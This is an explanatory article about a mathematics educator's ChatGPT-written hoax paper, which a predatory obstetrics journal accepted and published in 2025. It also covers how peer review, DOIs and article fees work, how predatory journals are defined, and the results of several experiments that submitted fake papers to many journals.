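# The nonsensical ChatGPT-written paper that a predatory obstetrics journal published in 2025

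## How a journal is supposed to work, and what makes one predatory

In November 2025 the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* published a nonsensical paper about the effect of mathematics teaching on childbirth. Pascual Diago, who teaches mathematics education at the University of Valencia, had generated it with ChatGPT and submitted it under a pseudonym. He described what he did in *Forget pickles and ice cream*, a guest post published on 30 January 2026 by Retraction Watch, a website that reports on withdrawn papers and research misconduct.

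### From submission to acceptance

At a journal that works as advertised, a manuscript has to get past several people before the journal publishes it. PLOS, a non-profit publisher of scientific journals, describes a fairly typical process in *Understanding the publication process*, which it wrote for its authors, though job titles and duties differ from journal to journal.

A technical editor first checks the manuscript for blurry figures, missing ethics statements and incomplete author affiliations. This is only a check on completeness, so a well-formatted fake can pass it. Then an editor who knows the subject decides whether the paper falls within the journal's scope and could meet its standards. If not, the editor rejects it without consulting anyone else (a "desk rejection"). A paper on mathematics teaching sent to an obstetrics journal should normally be rejected at this stage.

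If the editor sees promise in the paper, it goes to peer review, in which independent specialists assess it before the journal decides whether to publish it. PLOS typically gives reviewers about two weeks. They look for problems that a less specialized editor might miss, such as a method that cannot support the conclusion or a result that contradicts earlier work the authors never mention. Reviewers only advise. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, part of the standards published by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), does not require a journal to send every manuscript out for review or to follow the reviewers' recommendations. The editor has final responsibility for everything the journal prints.

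Usually the editor asks for changes. When the authors send a new version, the same editor checks whether they have dealt with each comment, and may consult the reviewers again if this is unclear. The paper then goes through acceptance in principle, another technical check, formal acceptance and typesetting. ICMJE allows an editor to reject the paper at any time before publication if doubts arise about its integrity.

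A journal's checks don't guarantee that a published paper is true. ICMJE acknowledges that people still debate the value of peer review. Reviewers rely mainly on the manuscript, and only some journals have an independent statistician analyse a clinical trial's data before accepting the paper, so invented but plausible numbers can get through an honest process. Obvious nonsense is much easier to stop, because anyone who reads the abstract carefully will notice it. Submitting an absurd manuscript therefore tests whether anyone at the journal reads it, which is a much lower standard than good reviewing.

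### DOIs and indexes

Around the time of publication, the publisher registers a permanent identifier for the paper, called a DOI (digital object identifier), so that readers can still find it if the journal's web address changes. Many publishers do this through Crossref, a membership organisation. They deposit the title, the authors' names, the date and the journal's name, and Crossref encourages them to add the abstract, the authors' affiliations and the list of references. A DOI "only indicates that the item exists", as Amdekar (2024) explains on Crossref's behalf in *Scholarly Metadata as Trust Signals*, though readers sometimes mistake it for a seal of approval.

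Getting the right to issue DOIs is not hard. According to Crossref's *ISR part two*, a 2022 account of how it admits members, staff check that an applicant is eligible, is not under sanctions, has told the truth about itself and has not been expelled from Crossref before. They do not investigate how members conduct peer review. In the preceding year Crossref admitted 2,322 members and declined 39 applications, 34 of which came in effect from one organisation it had expelled in 2019.

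Crossref has a reasonable defence of this low bar. Joining is one way a new publisher shows that it follows good practice, so admitting only proven publishers would shut newcomers out. Crossref also argues that open records expose bad publishers. That is true for analysts who process the records in bulk, but it does little for a reader who sees a DOI on an article and mistakes it for a sign of quality. Draft standards that Crossref has since put to its members would require publishers to state their author fees on their websites and forbid them from claiming independent peer review that does not take place. Crossref can expel members for deceptive conduct, but it still does not assess the quality of what they publish.

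The last step is listing in a scholarly index, a searchable database of publications. Google Scholar and OpenAlex collect records automatically and on a very large scale. Scopus, Web of Science and the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) select the journals they cover. Lius reports in *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time* that more than 100 volunteers from nearly 50 countries review journals by hand for DOAJ. A place in a selective index is some evidence of quality, and The Journalist's Resource quotes Alice Fleerackers, who studies how reporters cover research, advising journalists to look for it. It is not proof, because predatory journals have got into selective indexes too, as Grudniewicz, Moher and Cobey (2019) warn in *Predatory journals*. A decent new journal may also be missing from these indexes because it has to publish for a year before it can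 apply.

### The article processing charge

Subscription journals pay for editing by charging their readers, mostly university libraries. Open-access journals are free to read, and many cover their costs through an article processing charge (APC), a fee charged to the author for publishing an article. The author's university or funder often pays it.

The APC gives a publisher a financial reason to accept papers, because a rejected paper takes editorial time and brings in no revenue. Suppose a journal charges $2,000 per accepted paper and receives 100 manuscripts. It earns $60,000 if it accepts 30 of them and $200,000 if it accepts them all, and by accepting them all it can also save the expense of working out which 30 deserved to be published.

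A serious publisher has to protect its reputation, because careful authors will leave a journal that prints anything. It also keeps the people who handle the money separate from the people who judge the papers, and ICMJE's standards bar commercial interests from influencing editorial decisions. A publisher with no reputation to lose and no real editors has neither restraint.

So the fee creates a temptation, but it is a poor way to identify the publishers who give in to it. *Beyond Beall's List*, written for academic librarians in C&RL News, points out that many reputable open-access journals charge APCs, particularly in fields where grants pay for the research, and that many subscription journals also charge authors. PLOS One charges authors, and PLOS requires its editors to obtain at least one outside review, preferably two, before they accept a paper. According to *Problems and challenges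 of predatory journals* (2018), a predatory journal charges authors as an open-access journal does but omits the reviewing that the fee should pay for.

### What makes a journal predatory

A predatory journal takes or seeks fees from authors while providing little or none of the review and editing it advertises. The advertising matters because an author who pays a publisher that openly does without peer review knows what the money buys. Crossref does not object to such publishers, provided their websites make the lack of peer review clear.

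The word comes from Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, who in 2010 reviewed nine open-access publishers for the *Charleston Advisor* and called them predatory. Harnad (2010), in *"Predatory" Open-Access Scholarly Publishers*, circulated the key passage on a mailing list that April. Beall's complaint was that these publishers existed to exploit the author-pays model for profit. They spammed academics with calls for papers and with invitations to editorial boards that did nothing, and their peer review was in most cases "a façade". He added that any of them could disappear overnight and take its articles with it. (Koerber, Starkey and colleagues (2023), in *The Predatory Paradox*, date the coinage to 2008, but 2010 is the more usual date and the year of the review itself.)

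Beall went on to keep a public list of such publishers until 2017, and critics complained, with some justification, that it relied too much on his own judgment. For *Format Aside*, a panel of three people applied his criteria to both subscription and open-access journals in library science, and the exercise showed how subjective the criteria were.

In April 2019 a group of 43 people from ten countries met in Ottawa to agree on something firmer. They included researchers, publishers, funders, librarians and patients, and they needed three rounds of a structured survey and twelve hours of discussion. Even the word "predatory" was contentious. They considered "dark", "deceptive" and "illegitimate" before deciding that the existing term was too familiar to replace. Grudniewicz and colleagues published the outcome in *Nature* that December. Predatory journals and publishers, on this definition,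 "prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship", and four traits characterise them:

- false or misleading information, such as a fake impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) or a misrepresented editorial board;
- departures from good editorial and publishing practice, such as having no policy on retracting papers;
- a lack of transparency, for example about fees or about who runs the journal;
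- aggressive and indiscriminate solicitation, of which an invitation to someone outside the journal's field is a clear sign. Diago had received one.

The wording joins these traits with "and/or", so it does not settle how many of them a journal has to show.

The group left the intention to deceive out of its definition because outsiders can rarely establish it and because a badly funded journal can look much like a dishonest one. It also left out the quality of peer review, a decision that Grudniewicz and colleagues call their most controversial. Many legitimate journals keep their reviewers' reports confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the reviewing was any good, or in some cases whether it happened. The consensus definition therefore omits a failing that Beall and ICMJE both count among the main problems. This confidentiality also explains much of the appeal of a hoax paper,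 a deliberately worthless manuscript that someone submits to see whether a journal will accept it, because the hoaxer receives correspondence that outsiders never see.

The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of more than 140 academies of science, engineering and medicine, found the 2019 definition hard to apply and objected that it did not separate deceptive journals from low-quality ones. IAP's *Combatting Predatory Academic Journals and Conferences* (2022) uses a spectrum of practices instead of classifying each journal as predatory or not.

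| Place on the spectrum | Typical practice | Advice to authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent | Cloning a real journal's website to collect its papers and fees | Avoid at all costs |
| Deceptive | False statements about fees, peer review, indexing, ownership or editors | Avoid at all costs |
| Unacceptably low quality | Review too cursory to assess a paper; reluctance to investigate complaints | Do not publish there |
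| Low quality | Indiscriminate invitations; a careless or contradictory website | Do not publish there |
| Well-intentioned but low quality | A few of the same faults, in a journal that is trying to serve its field | Publish with care |
| Questionable | Established publishers that let rigour slip, for instance to speed up review | Choose a better journal where possible |

A journal counts as deceptive if it engages in even one deceptive practice, such as faking peer review. Careless peer review alone does not meet that standard, but an author who receives a few lines of generic comments may be unable to tell whether the review was careless or fake.

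MDPI, a large open-access publisher based in Switzerland, is the standard example of how hard it is to separate predatory publishers from legitimate ones. Beall put it on his list in 2014 and removed it in October 2015 after the company appealed. According to Koerber and colleagues, MDPI published 36,000 articles in 2017 and 167,000 in 2020. In 2019 the median time from submission to publication was 39 days. Critics think the company publishes as many articles as it can, too fast for careful review, because it earns an APC on each one. Defenders can answer that authors have always hated waiting and that the papers are still reviewed, even if quickly. The economist Paolo Crosetto, whom Koerber and colleagues quote, sees elements of both and prefers to call MDPI's methods "aggressive rent extracting".

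Neither Beall's charge nor the 2019 definition settles whether MDPI is predatory. Speed is not one of the four traits, and MDPI's reviewing is plainly not a façade at all of its journals, since IAP reports that scientists widely support some of them and find others problematic. Judging practices one at a time, as IAP proposes, fits MDPI better than a single label. But "predatory practices" now covers things that respectable publishers do, and a researcher with a finished manuscript still needs a clear answer about a particular journal.

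The word "predatory" also implies that authors are victims, but not all of them are. Some knowingly buy a quick publication for their CV because a degree or a promotion depends on the count. Others have sound work and cannot afford the fees of mainstream journals. Jennifer Byrne, who investigates research integrity at the University of Sydney, told Lius that she finds it "a bit patronizing" to treat authors as victims, and that good papers can turn up in questionable journals. But some authors are deceived. A researcher with no experienced colleague to ask may see a professional website, a familiar-sounding title and a promise of peer review, and learn of the fee only after the journal has accepted the paper. IAP argues that when the author knowingly takes part, the harm falls instead on research and the people who rely on it.

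## From the invitation to the published paper: the case in detail

Diago recognised the journal's invitation as spam and answered it to find out how the people behind such journals work. He already had a permanent university post and did not want an easy publication for his CV.

### The invitation and the reply

In August 2025, someone who signed as Henry Jackson invited Diago to write for the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology*, though Diago had never worked on obstetrics. In his post for Retraction Watch, Diago complains of constant invitations to journals and to fake conferences on the other side of the world, and calls this one the last straw. The Spanish newspaper *El País* put the number at ten emails a day. Briefly's *The prime numbers of pregnant women* includes the opening paragraphs of that article.

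Diago said people who send such offers should at least look at who receives them, in an interview for *Publishing has become dangerous*, published by the Basque science organisation Elhuyar. He has a degree in mathematics and a doctorate in astrophysics. Research jobs were scarce when he was looking in 2008 and 2009, and he passed up a chance to work at the Paris observatory because he did not want to move abroad. A private online university in the Valencia region hired him, and there he gradually moved from teaching mathematics to teaching future mathematics teachers. He joined the University of Valencia around 2015 or 2016, when posts in mathematics education opened there.

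He replied to Jackson in October. At one point he writes that he sent a manuscript then, but he had evidently sent only a title and an abstract, because the journal replied by asking for the full text. The title was "Obstetric Paradoxes and Didactic Equations: The Impact of Mathematical Teaching on Childbirth and Beyond", and ChatGPT had written the abstract.

### What the abstract contained

The abstract opens with the launch of a new discipline, "Gyneco-Obstetric Algebraic Didactics" (GOAD). The study's subjects are women in the last three months of pregnancy and first-year mathematics students, who learn mathematics through obstetric metaphors. The abstract reports that explaining non-Euclidean spaces (geometries in which the usual rule about parallel lines fails) through "pelvic retroversion", a backward tilt of the pelvis, raises calculus scores and reduces birth anxiety by 13.7%. It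 also reports that adding the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, to the charts that track labour gives participants a spontaneous appreciation of abstract algebra and "mild cravings for prime numbers". It ends with a call for further research on caesarean matrices and post-partum group theory.

The paper also contains two pieces of invented mathematics, an "Ovary-Function Theorem", which the abstract names but never states, and a "Cervix-Dilation Equation". The equation is missing from the Retraction Watch text, but *Pregnancy Cravings for Prime Numbers*, The Scientist's republication of Diago's post, gives it as D = √πr². If the square root covers the whole expression, D is about 1.77 times the radius, which is the side of a square with the same area as the opening. Midwives and doctors measure dilation as the diameter of the opening, which is twice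 the radius, so the equation would give about 8.9 centimetres for a cervix open to 10.

On 29 October someone called Amelia Sandra wrote from the editorial office to ask for the full article, so that the journal's "quality department" could evaluate it. An editor who had read the abstract and knew anything about obstetrics would have rejected the paper at this point, without sending it to a reviewer. Asking for the full text did not commit the journal to anything, and a patient editor might want to see more of a strange proposal, but this abstract left very little to find out.

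### The full paper

Diago went back to ChatGPT and asked for a complete article to match the title and abstract. According to *El País*, ChatGPT took a few minutes to produce six pages about experiments on 60 pregnant women and their fetuses that used mathematical metaphors to treat anxiety. Diago made sure that the paper had uninformative graphs, impossible results and unbelievable conclusions.

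He also planted jokes in the reference list, which included nonexistent works in nonexistent journals. Their supposed authors had names such as Sneakydez, Trickón, Sneakarez, Hoodvez and Cheatillo, which are mostly English words for dishonesty with Spanish endings. An English-speaking editor could get the joke without knowing Spanish.

The author's name was false too. Diago did not want credit for the paper or to have it listed among his real publications, so he signed it "Pascual Chiago". He kept the pseudonym close to his own name because he had to send the manuscript from his official university account, and that address includes his real surname. Elhuyar reports that he also gave Chiago a post in a department of mathematics education and obstetrics. The journal could have noticed that the surnames didn't match, and a quick look at the university's website would have shown that the department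 does not exist.

He submitted all this on 3 November. Within minutes Sandra replied that the article had gone to the journal's "professional review team". Diago assumed his experiment was over, because a reviewer would now have to read the paper.

### The review

The next email Diago mentions came nine days later, on 12 November, from a Susan Lee, who signed as a peer review assistant. Lee (2025), in *Revision Submission Requires Your Attention*, called the message a "final reminder" about a revised manuscript that Diago had not sent. Lee wrote that the journal had given him ample time and several reminders, that his silence was "a serious concern", and that the editorial office would take the matter further unless he explained himself in writing within 24 hours.

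Diago had not received any review comments, so he had not known that there was anything to revise. Lee may have invented the earlier reminders, or the journal may have sent its earlier messages only to the wrong address. A later email from the journal went to two addresses at the university, Diago's own and one in the name of Pascual Chiago. Even if the earlier messages went only to Chiago, the journal would have had to review the paper, ask for a revision and send reminders, all in nine days. PLOS gives its reviewers about two weeks for the review alone.

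The demand for money is harder to excuse. Before the editor had made a final decision on the paper, Lee told Diago that he had a professional obligation to complete the process by "clearing the due invoice without further delay". Diago says he received an invoice only after the final acceptance, so Lee may have sent him a form letter meant for authors who were further along. Either way, an employee whose job title was in peer review was chasing payment before acceptance, so the journal did not keep payment separate from editorial judgement.

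Lee warned that the journal was preparing to "escalate this matter to the department" but did not say which department. Diago found the tone threatening, but he had nothing to lose. A doctoral student who had submitted a real thesis chapter could easily have taken the warning to mean that the journal would complain to the university.

Diago received the review comments in six identical emails. The verdict was "ACCEPTED WITH MINOR MODIFICATIONS". Whoever wrote the comments called the manuscript "fairly written and interesting" and praised the author's hard work. Those phrases would fit any manuscript, and Diago reports no comments on the pregnant mathematicians, the anxiety figure or the graphs.

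The reviewer's one specific request made even less sense than the praise. It asked Diago to cite articles from the *Journal of Molecular Liquids* and *Spectrochimica Acta*, which publish chemistry and spectroscopy. A reader who commented under Diago's post looked up the four suggested articles and found that they all shared an author and that one was listed with the wrong volume number. Reviewers sometimes demand irrelevant citations to raise their own or a colleague's citation count, and the shared author naturally raises that suspicion here. The reader warned against assuming that this scientist was involved, and no evidence has since appeared that he was. Someone could have pasted the list in from a review of a different paper. Another reader checked the references in several other recent articles from the journal and found only plausible works on obstetrics and gynaecology, so the demand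 may not be routine there.

The journal did not skip peer review altogether. It produced a letter, a verdict and a request for revision, which it could cite if anyone accused it of publishing without review. A real but careless reviewer could have written the review, but only if that person did not take in the title. The review's content shows that the paper was not properly assessed, and Diago could make it public because he was the author. An honest author with a sound paper could have received the same letter and noticed only that the reviewer was friendly and wanted some odd citations.

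### Five minutes of revision

Diago sent the paper back five minutes later. He had highlighted random passages in yellow, as authors do to show an editor what they have changed, but he had changed only the reference list. He added the citations the reviewer had asked for, without checking whether they existed, and then invented some more.

Two of the new names were "Me-Lo, I." and "Nvent, O.", which together read *me lo invento*, Spanish for "I'm making it up". *El País* describes a single invented author, "Me-Lo I Nvent O", credited with four studies, while Diago describes two people. The pun works only when the names are side by side, so Diago probably listed them as co-authors and the newspaper combined them into one person.

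The editor sent the final acceptance in less than an hour. An editor could have compared the two versions in a few minutes, but the comparison would have shown that the author had ignored every comment except the one about citations and had highlighted sentences that were identical in both versions. The revision gave the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* a second chance to notice the hoax, and its references contained more clues than before.

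### An unpaid invoice and a published paper

Shortly afterwards, the journal sent an invoice for an article processing charge of $2,949 (roughly €2,500), due within two or three days. The price was ordinary, so an author could not have used it to recognise the journal as predatory. *Exercício de narcisismo acadêmico* (2026), an article in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP about special issues at large publishers, reports fees of €2,000 to €3,400 per paper.

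Diago did not pay. On 18 November he received a reminder from someone who signed as Robbie Williams, the name of an English pop singer. Williams (2025), in *1st reminder*, wished him well in stilted English and asked him to settle the "remaining balance" and approve the final proof, so as to "avert further proceedings" over the article. Williams attached the invoice and a PDF of the article. The journal had sent what it had labelled the final reminder six days earlier. The two emails came from different domains, neither of which was the journal website's. Diago had also looked for Jackson, Sandra and Lee among the staff on that website and found none of them, so an author with a complaint would have had trouble working out where to send it.

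This email went to both Diago and Chiago, so the journal had both surnames while preparing the paper for publication. No one there seems to have asked Diago about the difference.

He answered in the same spirit, with an angry reply full of references to the singer's songs and a receipt from the "CheatBank of Spain" that he had made with AI. It was his last message to the journal. A few days later he told a colleague the story, and then discovered that the paper was on the journal's website with a DOI. He had assumed that the journal would not publish without payment. Publication had taken at most about three weeks from the submission of the full text, well under MDPI's median in 2019.

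The journal wanted $2,949 but published the paper without it. It seems more likely that the journal publishes accepted papers first and collects afterwards than that someone in the office accepted the bank receipt as genuine. Pesquisa FAPESP's account suggests that the receipt was accepted, since it reports that nobody noticed the joke and that the paper appeared some days later. But Williams kept writing every five or six days to ask for payment, so the people in charge of the accounts did not think that Diago had paid. Putting a PDF online costs the journal very little, and once the paper is public, the author is in a weaker position because other journals generally refuse work that has already appeared elsewhere.

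An email that Diago received on 16 March 2026 supports this explanation. The sender told him that under ethical guidelines he "should publish it anywhere without withdrawal of your manuscript from our journal". The sender presumably left out a "not" and meant that Diago could not take the paper to another journal until this one had released it. The warning could not hurt Diago, whose paper was a joke, but it would have given someone with a year's real work in the paper a strong reason to pay.

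The journal was no more careful in production than in review. A reader of Diago's post found that another article in the same issue, by seemingly ordinary medical authors, carried the hoax's title in its recommended citation and in the header of every page of its PDF. Anyone who copied that citation would credit those authors with a study of mathematics teaching and childbirth. Neither the authors nor the journal caught the mistake before publication.

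On 18 March 2026, Diago posted an update under his article saying that he was still receiving requests for payment, four months after his last reply, and that other journals had begun sending invitations to "Dr. Pascual Chiago". He did not mention a retraction, and the email of two days earlier implies that the journal still regarded the manuscript as its own. On 31 January, *I Published a Fake Paper on Pregnancy Cravings for Prime Numbers* (2026), a post on the American law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, had credited the story to Pascual Chiago and linked to an archived copy of the paper in case the journal took the original down. No retraction or removal has come to light since then. *Entertaining Read* (2026), a post on WHSLA's blog for health librarians, noted in early February that Google Scholar and OpenAlex had indexed the paper.

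### The publisher

Pesquisa FAPESP identifies the journal's publisher as Heighten Science Publications, an open-access company. There is little public information about it. A reader who commented on Diago's post called the company well known in predatory publishing and wrote that it had been on Jeffrey Beall's list at least nine or ten years earlier. The claim is consistent with the dates of the list, but a listing that old is not evidence of how the company works today.

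The correspondence with Diago is better evidence. The 2019 consensus definition lists invitations far outside the recipient's field and a lack of openness about who runs the journal among the signs of a predatory journal. Retraction Watch posted in full the two emails in which Lee and Williams pressed for payment. The evidence for the review letter and the one-hour acceptance is Diago's description, which the published paper supports, since no competent reviewer could have approved it. Faked peer review alone would place the journal among the deceptive ones on the InterAcademy Partnership's spectrum. Sandra had promised Diago a quality department and a professional review team. The journal still asked for the full fee, although neither, if they exist, did its job on this paper.

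### How the press told it, and why Diago did it

The story spread quickly after Retraction Watch published it on 30 January 2026, and some accounts differed in small details. *El País* and Pesquisa FAPESP call Diago a mathematician. His first degree is in mathematics, but his doctorate is in astrophysics and he researches how people learn mathematics, especially with new technologies. The difference matters a little because "mathematician fools obstetricians" suggests a clash between two sciences, and there is no sign that an obstetrician ever saw the paper. *El País* also says he decided to try his luck in November, but he had replied to the invitation in October. In Portuguese, the reviewer's "fairly written" became *bem escrito* ("well written"), which is stronger praise.

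*AI-Generated Fake Article Exposes Predatory Scientific Journal* (2026) is a software-written entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) database of harm from AI. It classes the case as an "AI Incident" on the grounds that misuse of ChatGPT led directly to the spread of fraudulent content. ChatGPT wrote the six pages of nonsense, but they spread because a journal accepted them twice and put them online. Diago doubted that anyone needed AI to learn that predatory journals lack scientific rigour.

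The accounts differ most over his motives. According to the headlines, he set out to expose a fraud. He told *El País* that his intention was somewhere between a joke and a denunciation. In his own post, he admits that he is still not entirely sure why he did it. He first cites "a kind of vendetta" against the spam that academics receive every day, and then a wish to demonstrate what training courses teach about predatory journals.

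He gave Elhuyar a more personal reason. He had struggled to get his permanent post because of an unwritten rule about the date of one of his articles. He got the post in the end, but he thought this unfair and continued to resent it. He also criticised a system in which careers depend on publishing steadily. Researchers who have recently become mothers, or who look after relatives, fall behind because they cannot publish for a while, and he thinks the pressure pushes people towards unethical behaviour. The hoax was therefore aimed partly at the pressure to publish, which keeps journals like this one in business.

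The people who accepted the paper did not know why Diago had written it, so this does not change what the journal did. His reasons do explain why the hoax looks improvised. He did not decide in advance what would count as a pass or a failure. He expected the experiment to end on 3 November and carried on because the journal did. The fake receipt, which he later thought was perhaps excessive, did not test peer review.

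### How far one case goes

The journal missed at least four chances to stop this paper: when the abstract arrived, when the full text went to review, when the unchanged revision came back, and when someone prepared the proof. One such paper is enough to refute a promise that every submission gets a professional evaluation.

A single acceptance is not enough to estimate how often the journal breaks that promise, let alone how often other journals do. Diago chose this journal because it had spammed him with an invitation in a field he knew nothing about, which is already a sign of a bad journal. Published hoaxes will also always make acceptance look more common than it is, because an author whose hoax is rejected has no story to tell. One of the first readers to comment on Diago's post said that by now a rejection would be the real news. That may be a correct guess about this kind of journal,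 but measuring the rate requires sending fake papers to many journals and counting the rejections as well.

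## Experiments that sent fake papers to many journals

Researchers have tried to measure that rate by sending fake or worthless papers to many journals and counting the outcomes. Two teams had ChatGPT write the papers, as Diago did.

### Papers written by ChatGPT

Daniel Stockemer and Farah Fakri of the University of Ottawa published the most recent experiment in 2026, in *PS: Political Science & Politics*. Pędłowski (2026) describes the design and results in *Revistas predatórias abrem as porteiras para artigos feitos por ChatGPT*, on his Brazilian blog about science and politics. Stockemer and Fakri picked 144 suspected predatory journals from spam, Beall's list and a specialised database. They sent 68 of them engineering case studies from a set of ten, each about 800 words long and written entirely by ChatGPT. The texts contained technical inconsistencies and cited works that do not exist.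 Forty-six journals accepted, four rejected and 18 did not answer.

The other 76 journals received essays that undergraduates had written for their courses, mostly in their first years. Of the 51 journals that reached a decision, 39 accepted the essay, one published it immediately and 11 rejected it. This is a milder test, since a student essay can be sensible and correct without adding anything to the literature. But a journal of clinical and medical images published an essay about the debt crisis in the Global South, so nobody can have checked whether it fell within the journal's scope. The ChatGPT case studies had a higher acceptance rate than the essays, but this is weak evidence that the chatbot made a difference, because the two groups went to different journals in different fields.

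Stockemer and Fakri falsely told one journal that they had not used AI for their engineering paper. The journal accepted the paper and replied that it had passed the plagiarism test. Such a test compares a manuscript with existing texts, so it is not suited to catching newly generated ones. Looking up the references would have worked better. Stockemer was already warning political scientists about such acceptances in November 2025, at an International Political Science Association webinar on predatory journals (IPSA, 2025).

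In *Predatory publication of AI-generated research papers*, Burgiss, Tatum and colleagues at Virginia Tech (2024) describe making 256 submissions to suspect journals. They started from Kscien's list, a catalogue of 1,298 suspect publishers and journals that includes those on Beall's list, and kept only the entries that covered computing, engineering and related subjects. ChatGPT wrote the five papers they submitted, and every reference was fabricated. One paper was about speeding up bubble sort, a textbook method for putting a list in order, and another described a system that reminds employees to clock in. The team wanted papers that a novice might believe but that anyone with a bachelor's degree in the field would recognise as worthless.

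Burgiss and colleagues gave each submission its own invented author and email address, and then collected whatever arrived. In 115 cases nothing did. The other 141 submissions brought 588 emails, among them 55 acceptances and ten rejections. In the remaining 76 cases the journal wrote at least once but never announced a decision. (The paper's breakdown by route gives 21 acceptances for submissions by email and 37 for those through websites, which makes 58. The paper does not explain the difference, but three extra acceptances would change the percentages below by about two points at most.)

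The team answered none of these emails. In 61 cases the journal had asked the author to take a further step other than paying, so some of the 76 undecided cases may be journals that were still waiting for a reply. An author who cooperated would probably have received more acceptances, and perhaps more rejections too.

Journals immediately asked for money after 42 of the submissions, whether or not they had accepted the paper. The requests ranged from $30 to $2,599 and averaged $618 for accepted papers and $283 for papers the journal rejected or never decided on. Several journals cut the price by 40% to 94% when the author did not respond. Diago's invoice for $2,949 was higher than any of these requests.

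### Scrambled text and bad biology

Over 97 days in early 2020, communication researchers at four Spanish universities received 98 invitations to publish, the kind of email that had annoyed Diago. *Impact in the communication area of allegedly fraudulent journals' call for papers* (Segarra-Saavedra, Túñez-López and Custódio-Frazão-Nogueira, 2020) describes how a Spanish and Portuguese team answered 38 of them in the name of a fictitious researcher. They submitted an article that one of them had already published in Spanish, after shuffling its paragraphs into random order and running it through the translation program DeepL. They left the result uncorrected, with the tables and notes still in Spanish.

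Twenty journals replied, and 16 of them accepted the article, in less than a week on average. None rejected it, and none of the 16 asked for changes. One journal returned a form with marks of 8 and 9 out of 10, including an 8 for originality. Another ran plagiarism software, found a 22% overlap with the published original, sent the author the report and accepted the paper anyway. The fees averaged $245, but a few expensive journals account for much of that. More than half of the journals that charged in dollars asked for $150 or less.

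The absence of rejections is less remarkable given that Segarra-Saavedra and colleagues chose 38 journals they thought likely to accept a paper on this subject. The sample is also small. If these journals accept 85% of the papers they decide on, the rate Burgiss and colleagues found, a run of 16 acceptances would still happen about 7% of the time.

The best-known submission experiment predates all of these and used a harder test. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent a fake cancer study to 304 open-access journals, one for each publisher, and described the results in Science's *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* He wrote a program that produced hundreds of versions of the same paper, in which a molecule from a lichen slows the growth of cancer cells. Only the names of the molecule, the lichen and the type of cell changed. Biologists at Harvard helped him make the errors obvious but dull, because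 the data in an early draft were so odd that they seemed interesting.

The paper's main graph is supposed to show that larger doses have a larger effect, but the effect is the same at every dose. The treated cells also received a good deal of alcohol, and the untreated cells did not, so the alcohol alone could explain the result. In a second experiment, meant to show that the molecule makes radiotherapy work better, the comparison cells received no radiation. A reviewer needs to know a little biology to spot these faults, so Bohannon was testing for competent review, a higher standard than the one Diago tested with his abstract.

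By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Another 29 journals appeared to be abandoned, and 20 were still considering the paper. Only 36 of the 304 submissions received review comments that mentioned any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

Bohannon saw signs of review at 106 journals, and 70% of these accepted the paper. Of the 149 journals that decided without visible review, about 56% accepted it. This rate was probably lower because many of the better journals rejected the paper without sending it to reviewers. Most of the reviews dealt only with layout, formatting and language, so a review letter like the one Diago received is poor evidence that anybody assessed the science.

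### How to count the acceptances

How bad the results of these experiments look depends on which submissions are counted. Burgiss and colleagues had a fake paper accepted 55 times by suspected predatory journals, which is 21% of their 256 submissions, 39% of the 141 that received a reply and 85% of the 65 that received a decision.

The share of all submissions that were accepted is the right figure for predicting how many acceptance letters a batch of fake papers will get. It understates how willing working journals are to accept fakes, because submissions to dead websites and unread inboxes count as not accepted.

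The share of decisions that were acceptances is the better measure for judging peer review, because it counts only papers that a journal accepted or rejected. It may exaggerate the problem, though, because a journal that depends on fees has a strong reason to tell authors about an acceptance and little reason to tell them about a rejection.

The reply rate is hard to use for either purpose. Automatic acknowledgements and acceptance letters both count as replies, so the rate depends partly on the journals' software and on how long the researchers wait.

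| Experiment | Sent | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted, as a share of submissions | Accepted, as a share of decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockemer and Fakri, ChatGPT papers | 68 | 46 | 4 | 68% | 92% |
| Stockemer and Fakri, student essays | 76 | 40 | 11 | 53% | 78% |
| Burgiss and colleagues | 256 | 55 | 10 | 21% | 85% |
| Segarra-Saavedra and colleagues | 38 | 16 | 0 | 42% | 100% |
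| Science, all journals | 304 | 157 | 98 | 52% | 62% |

The *Science* experiment included many journals that nobody suspected of being predatory. Among the publishers on Beall's list that reached a decision, 82% accepted, which is close to what later teams found with quite different papers in other fields. Acceptances are a fairly stable share of decisions across these experiments, but their share of submissions varies more, in large part because many submissions never led to a decision. That was true of three quarters of the submissions by Burgiss and colleagues, compared with about a quarter of Stockemer and Fakri's ChatGPT papers.

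A journal may not reach a decision on a fake paper because it has closed, a spam filter caught the manuscript, or its office is slow. During the six months of the Virginia Tech experiment, 38 of the suspect publishers' web addresses stopped leading to a publisher, and 11 of those led to gambling content instead. But an editor may also have recognised the paper as rubbish and deleted it.

The true acceptance rate for Stockemer and Fakri's ChatGPT papers is between 68%, if every journal that never decided would have rejected the paper, and 94%, if every one would have accepted it. Most of the journals in their sample would therefore take such a paper. The same calculation for Burgiss and colleagues gives a range of 21% to 96%. Acceptances far outnumbered rejections in their experiment, but the results don't show whether most of the journals on their list would have accepted.

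The share of fake papers that a journal accepts also determines how strongly an acceptance suggests that a paper is sound. Suppose that a journal accepts every sound paper and 92% of the worthless ones. By Bayes' rule, an acceptance then multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by 1/0.92, or about 1.09. A reader who initially gave the paper a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to 52%. If the journal accepted only 45% of worthless papers, the same reader could raise it to 69%. These figures are upper limits, because an acceptance would be weaker evidence if the journal also rejected some sound papers.

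### Would reputable journals have done better?

The experiments with ChatGPT papers cannot show whether predatory journals review papers worse than legitimate ones do. Burgiss and colleagues avoided journals they expected to be legitimate, for ethical reasons, though they think a better test of predatory behaviour will need to include them. Stockemer and Fakri, and the team that answered the Spanish invitations, also wrote only to journals they had grounds to suspect. A high acceptance rate among such journals would not rule out equally bad reviewing elsewhere.

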